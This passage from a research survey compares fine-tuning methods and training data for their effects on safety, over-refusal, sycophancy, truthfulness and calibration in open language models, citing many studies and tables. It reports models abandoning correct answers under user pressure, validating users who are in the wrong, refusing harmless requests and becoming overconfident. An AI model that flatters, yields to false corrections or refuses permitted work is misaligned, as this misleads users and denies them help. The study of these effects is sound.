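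The Alpaca model's own answers were unlike those in SafeRLHF, and DPO is least reliable when the two differ. Extra SFT on safe answers from the dataset narrowed that difference. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe helped further, probably because such a pair teaches the model to favour one harmful answer over another. For the last row, the model wrote new answers in each round and a reward model labelled them.

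The PPO and DPO rows differ by 44 points in safety, but the gap was under 4 points with a better starting model and cleaner data. PPO still produced more helpful answers than the safest DPO versions. The study didn't test over-refusal, so some of the safest models may also decline many harmless requests.

PPO needed careful settings to do this well. On a programming test, PPO with small batches cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%.

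### The same dataset, with the opposite result

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers (SFT), then trained the resulting model with either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across both methods, mostly because of the SFT step. The 25% seems to be a relative fall, so the drop in percentage points would be smaller.

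Ivison and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, but DPO and PPO both slightly raised their model's truthfulness. They started from a model already trained to chat and did no SFT on the HH-RLHF answers. The models differed too, and the two studies may have scored TruthfulQA differently. Still, whether truthfulness rose or fell seems to have depended on the training before DPO or PPO, rather than on which of the two was used.

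Li and colleagues also asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 biased statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% with both PPO and DPO, again mostly because of SFT. They interpret this as sycophancy, but the models may simply have become more likely to say yes to any question. In their ethics test, the models had to say whether each action was against human morality, and every action was wrong. The rate of incorrect "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. A general tendency to say yes would explain both the apparent gain in ethics and the apparent loss of fairness.

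### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Many open recipes have since replaced PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant that needs no value model. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer counts as 0.75 better than expected and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. The original version of GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

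Developers often combine GRPO with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, so no reward model is needed. This removes one way human preferences for flattery or confident prose could enter training, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers.

Training on fresh answers, written by the model as it learns, seems to matter more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with ordinary DPO, 58.7% with DPO on fresh answers, and 58.1% with GRPO. Updating the model that wrote the answers only once every 100 steps worked just as well. They didn't measure safety or honesty, but the pattern matches what Xu and colleagues found for safety, where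 DPO on fresh answers caught up with PPO.

Training on answers the model has recently written may also help it keep its parent's refusals. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with GRPO using verifiable rewards on four Llama and Qwen instruct models. They trained each model on one task and tested it on others, including two safety datasets. GRPO matched SFT's gains on most target tasks with hardly any loss on the others, while SFT caused clear losses. Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model usually made little difference, so the penalty wasn't the main protection against these losses. SFT also did much less damage when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues averaged the safety results with results for other abilities, so the averages don't show how much of the benefit concerned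 refusal.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports that training with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without making models less safe. But one model in the 2026 audit shows that this kind of training can still change refusals. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the function-calling fine-tune that became so reluctant to answer harmless questions, is the only small model that Han and Takahashi list as trained with verifiable rewards. Its model card mentions "refusal penalties". The weight table they measured had changed by only 0.1%.

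Reinforcement learning can improve safety more than other methods when it rewards safe answers. In *InvThink* (2025), GRPO beat DPO on every benchmark when both started from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than SFT or a preference method that used fixed answers. Both papers were written to promote their own safety training, so their results are little evidence about a fine-tune whose reward has nothing to do with safety.

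*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), the largest controlled comparison, suggests that rankings of these methods don't generalise well across model sizes or tasks. It used about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. None of 19 variants significantly beat plain DPO in five runs each. In the 1.5B models, the best and worst of five main methods were 19.3 points apart on the school mathematics they had trained on, but all five were within half a point of each other on general tests. The comparison covered only mathematics and general ability, and its eight main methods didn't include PPO.

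Li also found a software bug that made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. Other comparisons that used the same software may therefore have understated the random variation between runs.

### Calibration and sycophancy

Controlled evidence on calibration is thin, and most of it concerns GRPO rather than PPO. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave its chosen label or, for longer answers, the probability it gave "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table gives averages over seven tests.

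| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

SFT was clearly best. DPO and GRPO left the model overconfident, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still lower than before tuning. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even if confidence is no more informative. DPO made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

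In this experiment, SFT taught the model almost exactly what the test measured, because the training data covered all seven tasks and included examples of judging whether an answer was correct. The result therefore doesn't mean that SFT generally improves calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found better calibration after SFT than after GRPO, even on data unlike the training set, but there too SFT trained the model directly on the final decision. Community fine-tuning on short stories or role-play doesn't include this kind of training.

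Xie and colleagues argue from theory that PPO should cause overconfidence as GRPO does, but they didn't test it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared the two methods on tasks where models predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. Models trained with PPO made well-calibrated predictions, while those trained with GRPO were overconfident. The overconfidence came from GRPO's division by the spread of the group's scores, and removing that step fixed it. Two developers who both say they used GRPO could therefore get different calibration if their software handles this step differently.

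The reward matters as well. In *LoVeC* (2025), which rewarded models for stating confidence that matched the facts, GRPO produced better-ordered confidence scores than DPO. Ordinary preference training has no such reward, and reward models can favour confident answers, as a later section explains.

The ambiguous agreement test by Li and colleagues seems to be the only controlled comparison of DPO with PPO on sycophancy. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared DPO with SFT when adapting models to the views of particular social groups. The two were nearly equal on factual measures of sycophancy, but SFT scored lower on social ones, such as how much a model validates the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on preference pairs transferred sycophancy under DPO and six other preference objectives.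 The next section covers this result.

### How often do community developers use PPO?

The 2026 audit suggests that PPO is rare among community fine-tunes, though nobody seems to have counted how many use it. PPO isn't listed on the model cards of the audit's 14 small checkpoints or its eight larger fine-tunes. Of the 11 small checkpoints that are community fine-tunes, one used SFT and DPO, one used SFT and GRPO, and one used verifiable rewards. Most of the others list SFT.

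If those 19 models were a random sample, PPO could still account for up to about 15% of community fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi instead picked models with varied training methods, which makes the absence of PPO stronger evidence that it is rare. Some model cards are too vague to rule it out, including those for six of the larger models, which list only LoRA, a method compatible with DPO, PPO or SFT.

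*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted preference method. The most likely reason is that DPO is cheaper than PPO. PPO usually keeps a reward model, a value model and a reference model alongside the one in training, and much of the training time goes to generating answers. For OpenAI's largest InstructGPT models, PPO took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, according to figures quoted in *Large Language Models*. DPO needs only a file of preference pairs, and many such files are free to download.

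PPO and GRPO still affect many community fine-tunes through the models they start from. Meta used PPO to train the chat version of Llama 2, and GRPO was the last training stage for the Qwen3 model that Xie and colleagues tested. A fine-tune made by running SFT on such a model inherits the effects of that earlier training, even if its model card mentions only SFT.

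## Which training data make a fine-tune agree with users who are wrong?

A fine-tune can learn to agree with users who are wrong if it is trained on answers from a model that readily does so, even if nothing in the data looks sycophantic. In preference training, the result depends on how the model that wrote the chosen answers differs from the one that wrote the rejected ones. SFT data also matter, and for some kinds of sycophancy they seem to matter more than preference data.

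Most of this evidence comes from a few open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour appears. Four studies from 2026 compared these checkpoints. Their results seem to conflict about which stage is responsible, largely because the studies tested different behaviours.

### A rise with no visible cause

The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo-3-7B with its training data and a checkpoint from each training stage: SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Camila Blank and colleagues used these checkpoints to find out at which stage the model learned to abandon correct answers.

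The study used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model it tested answered correctly. It followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake.", none of which named a different answer. The model gave up 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the last stage. Only 7% of the MMLU test questions were easy enough for every model to answer correctly, so these rates would probably be higher on harder questions.

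The DPO dataset has about 260,000 preference pairs, and almost none resemble this test. Only 4% contain more than one turn. Among those, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and in all 11 both the chosen and the rejected answer do what the user asks.

They also had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rate every pair for agreement with the user's views. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the rejected one 89% of the time. If the model had learned from the visible content of the data, DPO should have made it slightly less sycophantic.

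### The gap between two teachers

In nearly half of the pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Preference data is easy to produce this way, because the larger model's answers are usually better and nobody has to judge each pair. For a second set of the same size, GPT-4.1 picked better and worse answers from a pool written by 23 open models. When Blank and colleagues trained on each set separately, the model gave up 38.1% of its correct answers after the first set and 21.1% after the second.

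The two Qwen teachers behave very differently on the same test. Qwen3-32B gives up 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The DPO objective suggests how this difference could reach the student through unrelated prompts. If one teacher, $C$, wrote every chosen answer and another, $R$, wrote every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

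where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each teacher would write answer $y$. Training therefore moves the student towards whatever $C$ would write and $R$ would not. That includes length and tone, and it may include how the teachers would react to a challenge that never appears in the data. Blank and colleagues approximated this last part with the teachers' own rates of giving way, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. For the two Qwen teachers, it is $\ln(13.6/0.6)$, or about 3.1.

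They then trained 15 more students from the same SFT checkpoint, using answers that other pairs of teachers gave to the same prompts. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the students gave way ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows eight of the pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Log-ratio | Correct answers the student gave up |
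|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| No DPO (SFT checkpoint) | | | 12.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
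| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The top and bottom rows use the same two teachers with the labels reversed. The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, while its full results give 38.1%. Reversing the labels is not a cure, because it cut the student's MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, and the student still agreed 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer. Accuracy fell partly because the student picked up its small teacher's rambling style and often hit the length limit before answering.

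The regression is weaker evidence than its $R^2$ suggests. Six of the 16 teacher pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, and those six supply all the extreme ratios. Without them, the published rates give an $R^2$ of about 0.2, partly because the remaining ratios cover a narrow range.

Model size could also explain these results. Larger models tend to be more capable as well as more sycophantic, so the student might be learning to resemble a more capable model in general. In every Qwen and Llama pair, the student gave in to users more than the SFT checkpoint did when the larger model wrote the chosen answers, and less when the smaller model wrote them. This was true even for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, where the larger model is less sycophantic. The OLMo 2 pairs favour the original explanation, teacher sycophancy, because the student gave in more when the smaller, more sycophantic model wrote the chosen answers.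 Each explanation predicts the right direction for 14 of the 16 pairs.

Under either explanation, the choice of teacher models determines the result. The clearest evidence comes from Tülu 3, the same institute's recipe for turning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model into a chat model. Its official DPO stage reduced how often the model gave way from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the starting checkpoint and the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

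### Other training methods, and filtering

SFT on the chosen answers alone raised OLMo 3's rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. This fits the explanation, since SFT doesn't use the rejected teacher's answers.

Six other preference objectives produced rates from 32.4% to 44.5%, all above DPO's 31.6%. The highest figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies to a challenge contained no usable answer. The results show that the problem isn't specific to DPO, but not which objective is worst, because the learning rates and other settings also differed.

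If a small number of bad pairs were responsible, a developer could find and remove them. Blank and colleagues tried this, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect. Their method looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ inside the model in the same way that the model after DPO differs from the model before it. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

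Another method picked out the 25,000 pairs predicted to most encourage yielding to social pressure. Students trained on them were at most 3 points more sycophantic than those trained on 25,000 random pairs. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset, so a developer who reads a few hundred examples is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

The rate also rose with the amount of data, from 14.3% with a random subset of 10,000 pairs from the two-teacher data to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A community developer with a few thousand pairs would probably transfer much less sycophancy at the same settings, although more passes through the data or a higher learning rate could change that.

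### The case against blaming preferences

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B in three ways:

- A factual test disputes the model's answers to maths and medical questions.
- An opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user on politics, philosophy and language research.
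- A social test measures whether the model validates people who ask for advice, avoids direct guidance and accepts their version of events.

In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly samples of each training dataset produced it. Preference examples scored clearly higher than SFT examples only in OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and in each model the four highest-scoring datasets were all for SFT. High-scoring data often involved personas and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad".

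The data analysis is weaker evidence than the tests. The pattern may partly reflect a warm tone, and strengthening it in OLMo 3 barely changed how sycophantic the model's answers were. Yang and colleagues also didn't retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets, so the scores show only that a dataset resembles sycophantic behavior, not that training on it causes that behavior.

The 92% figure also understates the importance of the later stages. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83% of the post-DPO model's excess over 50%. For OLMo 3, the SFT checkpoint had only 68% of the final model's excess. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

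The average social score rose by just 4 points, but DPO caused larger changes on one part of that test, which uses posts from people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of emotional validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and its rate of indirect answers from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered its acceptance of the poster's version of events from 87.7% to 70.5%. Of these three changes, the average includes only the one in emotional validation.

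### How both findings can hold

The two teams tested the same published checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so their results can be compared. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

| Test | OLMo 3: SFT | DPO | Final | Tülu 3: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge names no answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Challenge names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
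| Factual test (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion test (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social test (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OLMo 3's large jump at the DPO stage appears only when the user names no alternative answer. When the user names a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gives in 97.5% of the time, which leaves little room for DPO to raise the rate. In Yang and colleagues' factual test, users who dispute a correct answer always name a wrong one, so the test would largely miss the change that Blank and colleagues found. In the top row, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scores only 40% as high as its DPO checkpoint, far below 92%.

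The recipes differ as well. Tülu 3's own DPO data made the model more likely to keep its answers when challenged, and SmolLM3's preference training raised none of its three scores. An average over these recipes is weak evidence of what a dataset like OLMo 3's can do. Blank and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model, so their experiments are better evidence about causes, but Yang and colleagues covered more kinds of sycophancy.

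In half of the exchanges in the factual test, the user also states the wrong claim before asking the question, instead of disputing an answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that agreeing with a claim stated beforehand and giving in to a dispute are separate behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

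For claims placed before the question, they measured how strongly the claim moves the model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a claim makes a wrong answer seven times as likely relative to the right one. A base model that favoured the right answer by 3 to 1 will switch, but a chat model that favoured it by 50 to 1 will not, even though the claim shifted the odds by the same factor in both. Training after the base stage made every model hold its answers more firmly, so a chat model can change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

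Base models already deferred to such claims, and they ranked sources much as the released models built from them did. For example, a professor's claim swayed them more than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten comparisons of this kind, base and released models agreed on which source swayed them more in 196 of 200 cases.

The results were different when the user challenged an answer in conversation by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every chat-trained checkpoint gave up more correct answers than its base model did, at every level of certainty. This behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, which fits Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO had opposite effects in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3.

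When the user's reply named a wrong answer, chat-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. Most switched almost as often when they were certain of their original answer as when they were uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an exception, switching on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. Some training recipes therefore do produce models that switch less often when they are more certain.

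SFT and preference training may also be less separate than these comparisons imply. Yang and colleagues note that models with preference training wrote much of the SFT data in these recipes. A habit from one company's preference training could therefore pass through a teacher model's answers into an SFT dataset, and then into a community fine-tune whose maker used no preference data. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

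### What the base model passes on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Each test began with a short story told by someone who had done something questionable. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. They compared the model's response with its response to a neutral reply, because models sometimes change their verdict without any pressure.

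In most lineages, models already tended to change their verdicts when given an opposing opinion, before any SFT or preference training. In OLMo-3-7B, this tendency rose most sharply late in pretraining, when the developers added data that included instructions. The extra chance of changing a verdict under an opposing opinion went from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. Developers therefore can't assume that a base model lacks this tendency. The median change from base model to released model was 11 points, in either direction.

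This seems to conflict with the finding that base models mostly keep their answers. One reason may be that the model had not produced the challenged verdict itself. The user's opinion also favored the opposite verdict, which is closer to suggesting a specific alternative than to simply asking "Are you sure?"

Two models can also yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to use results from a related checkpoint to predict how much pressure would affect a released model on each of 240 moral stories. They scored the predictions after accounting for how the related checkpoint behaved without pressure. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means that the checkpoint's behaviour under pressure did not improve them.

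The model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98 when the user stated an opposing opinion. The best model trained separately from the same base scored at most 0.44, and the base model scored at most 0.15.

Fine-tunes of the same base model can respond very differently to an opposing opinion. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hearing an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, an outside developer's fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own instruct model, made from the same base.

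Testing Meta's model therefore doesn't show when Hermes 3 will agree with users who are wrong. A light LoRA fine-tune of an instruct model may resemble its parent more closely, as neighbouring stages of the same training recipe often do, but Huang and Cai didn't test such fine-tunes.

### Data that reduce sycophancy

A small dataset can reduce sycophancy if the developer designs it for that purpose. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO with LoRA on 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions to discourage agreement with false beliefs. Sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B-IT.

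Pandey also trained the models on neutral pairs as a control. The main results use this control to check changes inside the models, not the drop in sycophancy. Some of the drop could therefore come from extra DPO of any kind, although neutral pairs seem unlikely to cause a fall of 24 to 26 points. The test also had only one turn. It doesn't show whether the models would keep a correct answer under repeated pressure or still accept a correction when the user is right.

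More factual training data may not help much, because the models often seem to detect the error before agreeing with it. Pandey found a small set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that respond to false statements whether or not a user is pressing the model to agree. Disabling them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts (69% before and 70% after).

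Changing the whole chat-training recipe can greatly increase or reduce sycophancy. Pandey measured sycophancy of 39% in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base with newer training. Zephyr-7B, a descendant of Mistral-7B tuned with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the Mistral model. Neither comparison identifies which training data caused the difference.

Developers who need preference data for another purpose can choose teachers that give in to users who are wrong about equally often, as Blank and colleagues recommend, or have a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. In their experiments, training the student to prefer OLMo-2-32B's answers to OLMo-2-7B's left its rate of giving in almost unchanged (11.9%, compared with 12.5% before) and slightly raised its MMLU accuracy. But MMLU is a poor measure of the quality of longer answers, so this pair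 may have taught the student less of what the developer wanted.

Training on opinion data can reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* trained four instruct models on the survey answers of 13 American social groups. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating of people who were in the wrong, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less so. But the models trained on Democrats' answers gave up fewer correct facts under pressure than they had before that training.

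SFT on these opinions made all 52 fine-tunes more direct, probably because the example replies argued for one side without hedging. Nearly all also accepted the user's version of events more readily. Each fine-tune was trained only once, so the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance.

### Why an unnamed teacher matters

The size of these effects suggests that knowing who wrote the training answers can be more useful than knowing the training method. The table compares results from Blank and colleagues' test with challenges that name no answer.

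| What differed | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or DPO, on OLMo 3's preference data | 21.3% | 31.6% | 10.3 points |
| DPO or ORPO (another preference objective), on the same data | 31.6% | 44.1% | 12.5 points |
| Tülu 3's own answers or the Qwen teachers' answers, with DPO on the same prompts | 7.0% | 27.0% | 20.0 points |
| Which Qwen teacher wrote the chosen answers, with DPO on the same prompts | 0.6% | 38.1% | 37.5 points |

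All the students had 7 or 8 billion weights. Each figure comes from one checkpoint, so another training run could change the gaps. The last row is an extreme case, because few developers would deliberately prefer a tiny model's answers.

The Tülu 3 comparison is closer to a choice community developers face. Someone who wants cheap preference data can take good answers from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model, as OLMo 3's developers did. A description that lists only "DPO" would fit both Tülu 3 models in the table, although one abandons nearly four times as many correct answers as the other.

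Without the teachers' names, a user has to test the fine-tune and its parent directly. The test should include some challenges that name a wrong answer and some that name no answer. If the parent already gives way almost every time a wrong answer is named, the fine-tune can hardly do worse on those challenges, but the others may still reveal a change. The test should also check that the fine-tune still accepts corrections when it is wrong.

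## Why do fine-tunes become overconfident?

Turning a base model into a chat model usually makes it far too sure of its answers. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.02 in the base model Gemma-3-12B to 0.53 in Google's instruct version, and from 0.06 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B. Preference training probably causes more of this overconfidence than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Among fine-tunes of the same parent, the choice of SFT data and a setting called label smoothing can also make a large difference.

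### From base to instruct

The MMLU-Pro figures come from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*.

| Model | ECE: base | ECE: instruct | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
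| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the change is in confidence. The instruct version of Gemma-3-12B is right 40% of the time. If it is overconfident throughout, a 53-point gap between confidence and accuracy means its average confidence is about 93%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Blending an instruct model's weights with its base model's recovers some of the lost calibration, as the next section explains.

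These gaps matter when two fine-tunes in a lineage have different parents. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B starts from an ECE of 0.06 on this test, while a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts from 0.45. The gaps don't explain why two fine-tunes of the same instruct model differ, since both inherit the same overconfidence. They also don't show which part of chat training causes the overconfidence, because an instruct model has usually had SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning.

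### The chat template

Testers normally run a base model on plain text and an instruct model inside its chat template, so part of the gap could come from the template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) isolated the template's effect in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by running six instruct models both with and without their templates. The table gives ECE on MMLU. This ECE counts the model's confidence in all four options, not only in the one it picks, so the figures aren't comparable with those for MMLU-Pro.

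| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points (0.131), and the template added another 2.7. The template accounts for about half of the total rise in the two Llama models but almost none in Qwen3-4B. If a tester used the template for one fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B and plain text for another, this difference alone could create an ECE gap of about 5 points.

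The template seems to matter partly because it marks an answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked models how likely it was to be right. When the answer appeared as their own, the models were more confident by 16 points in the probability they gave to "true", 18 points when they stated a percentage, and 27 points when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

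This suggests a simple fix, which is to present the fine-tune's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence estimate. Compared with presenting the answer as the model's own, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model expressed its confidence.

### SFT on fixed answers

SFT doesn't have to cause overconfidence. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Suppose a question appears many times in the data, with answer A in 70% of cases and answer B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the average loss is

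$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, so the model gets a lower loss by matching the true frequency than by being nearly certain.

Most SFT datasets contain each question once, with one answer. The loss for that example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and it keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. A model that can memorise its training data, especially over several passes, lowers its loss by pushing $p$ towards 1. That high confidence can then carry over to questions the model can't answer.

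Label smoothing is a way to test this explanation, because it changes only the target. Ordinary SFT asks for a probability of 1 on the training token $y$. Label smoothing takes away a small share $\beta$ and spreads it over all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

$$q(v) = (1-\beta)\,[v = y] + \frac{\beta}{|V|}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the target probability for token $v$, and the square brackets equal 1 if $v$ is the training token and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the training token a probability of about 90%, so becoming more certain than that doesn't reduce the loss.

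In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three base models on three public instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. Each row of the table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU for fine-tunes of one base model.

| Parent and method | Alpaca | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary SFT | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
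| Mistral-7B, smoothing | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary SFT | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3-8B, smoothing | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SFT | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| Gemma-2-2B, smoothing | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The best available evidence on why fine-tunes of the same parent differ in calibration comes from nine comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with and without label smoothing. Without smoothing, Llama-3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after OpenHermes, and Mistral-7B's was nearly twice as high. The dataset made almost no difference for Gemma-2-2B, but smoothing cut its ECE by more than 0.2 in every case. Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine comparisons and changed accuracy by about one point at most.

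The experiment doesn't show what is wrong with Alpaca. The datasets differ in size, style and subject, and the researchers chose a learning rate for each model separately, so the strength of the training may have differed too. Their results on another test, HellaSwag, also appear to contain a copying error, because the Mistral and Gemma figures after training on Alpaca are identical in all six places.

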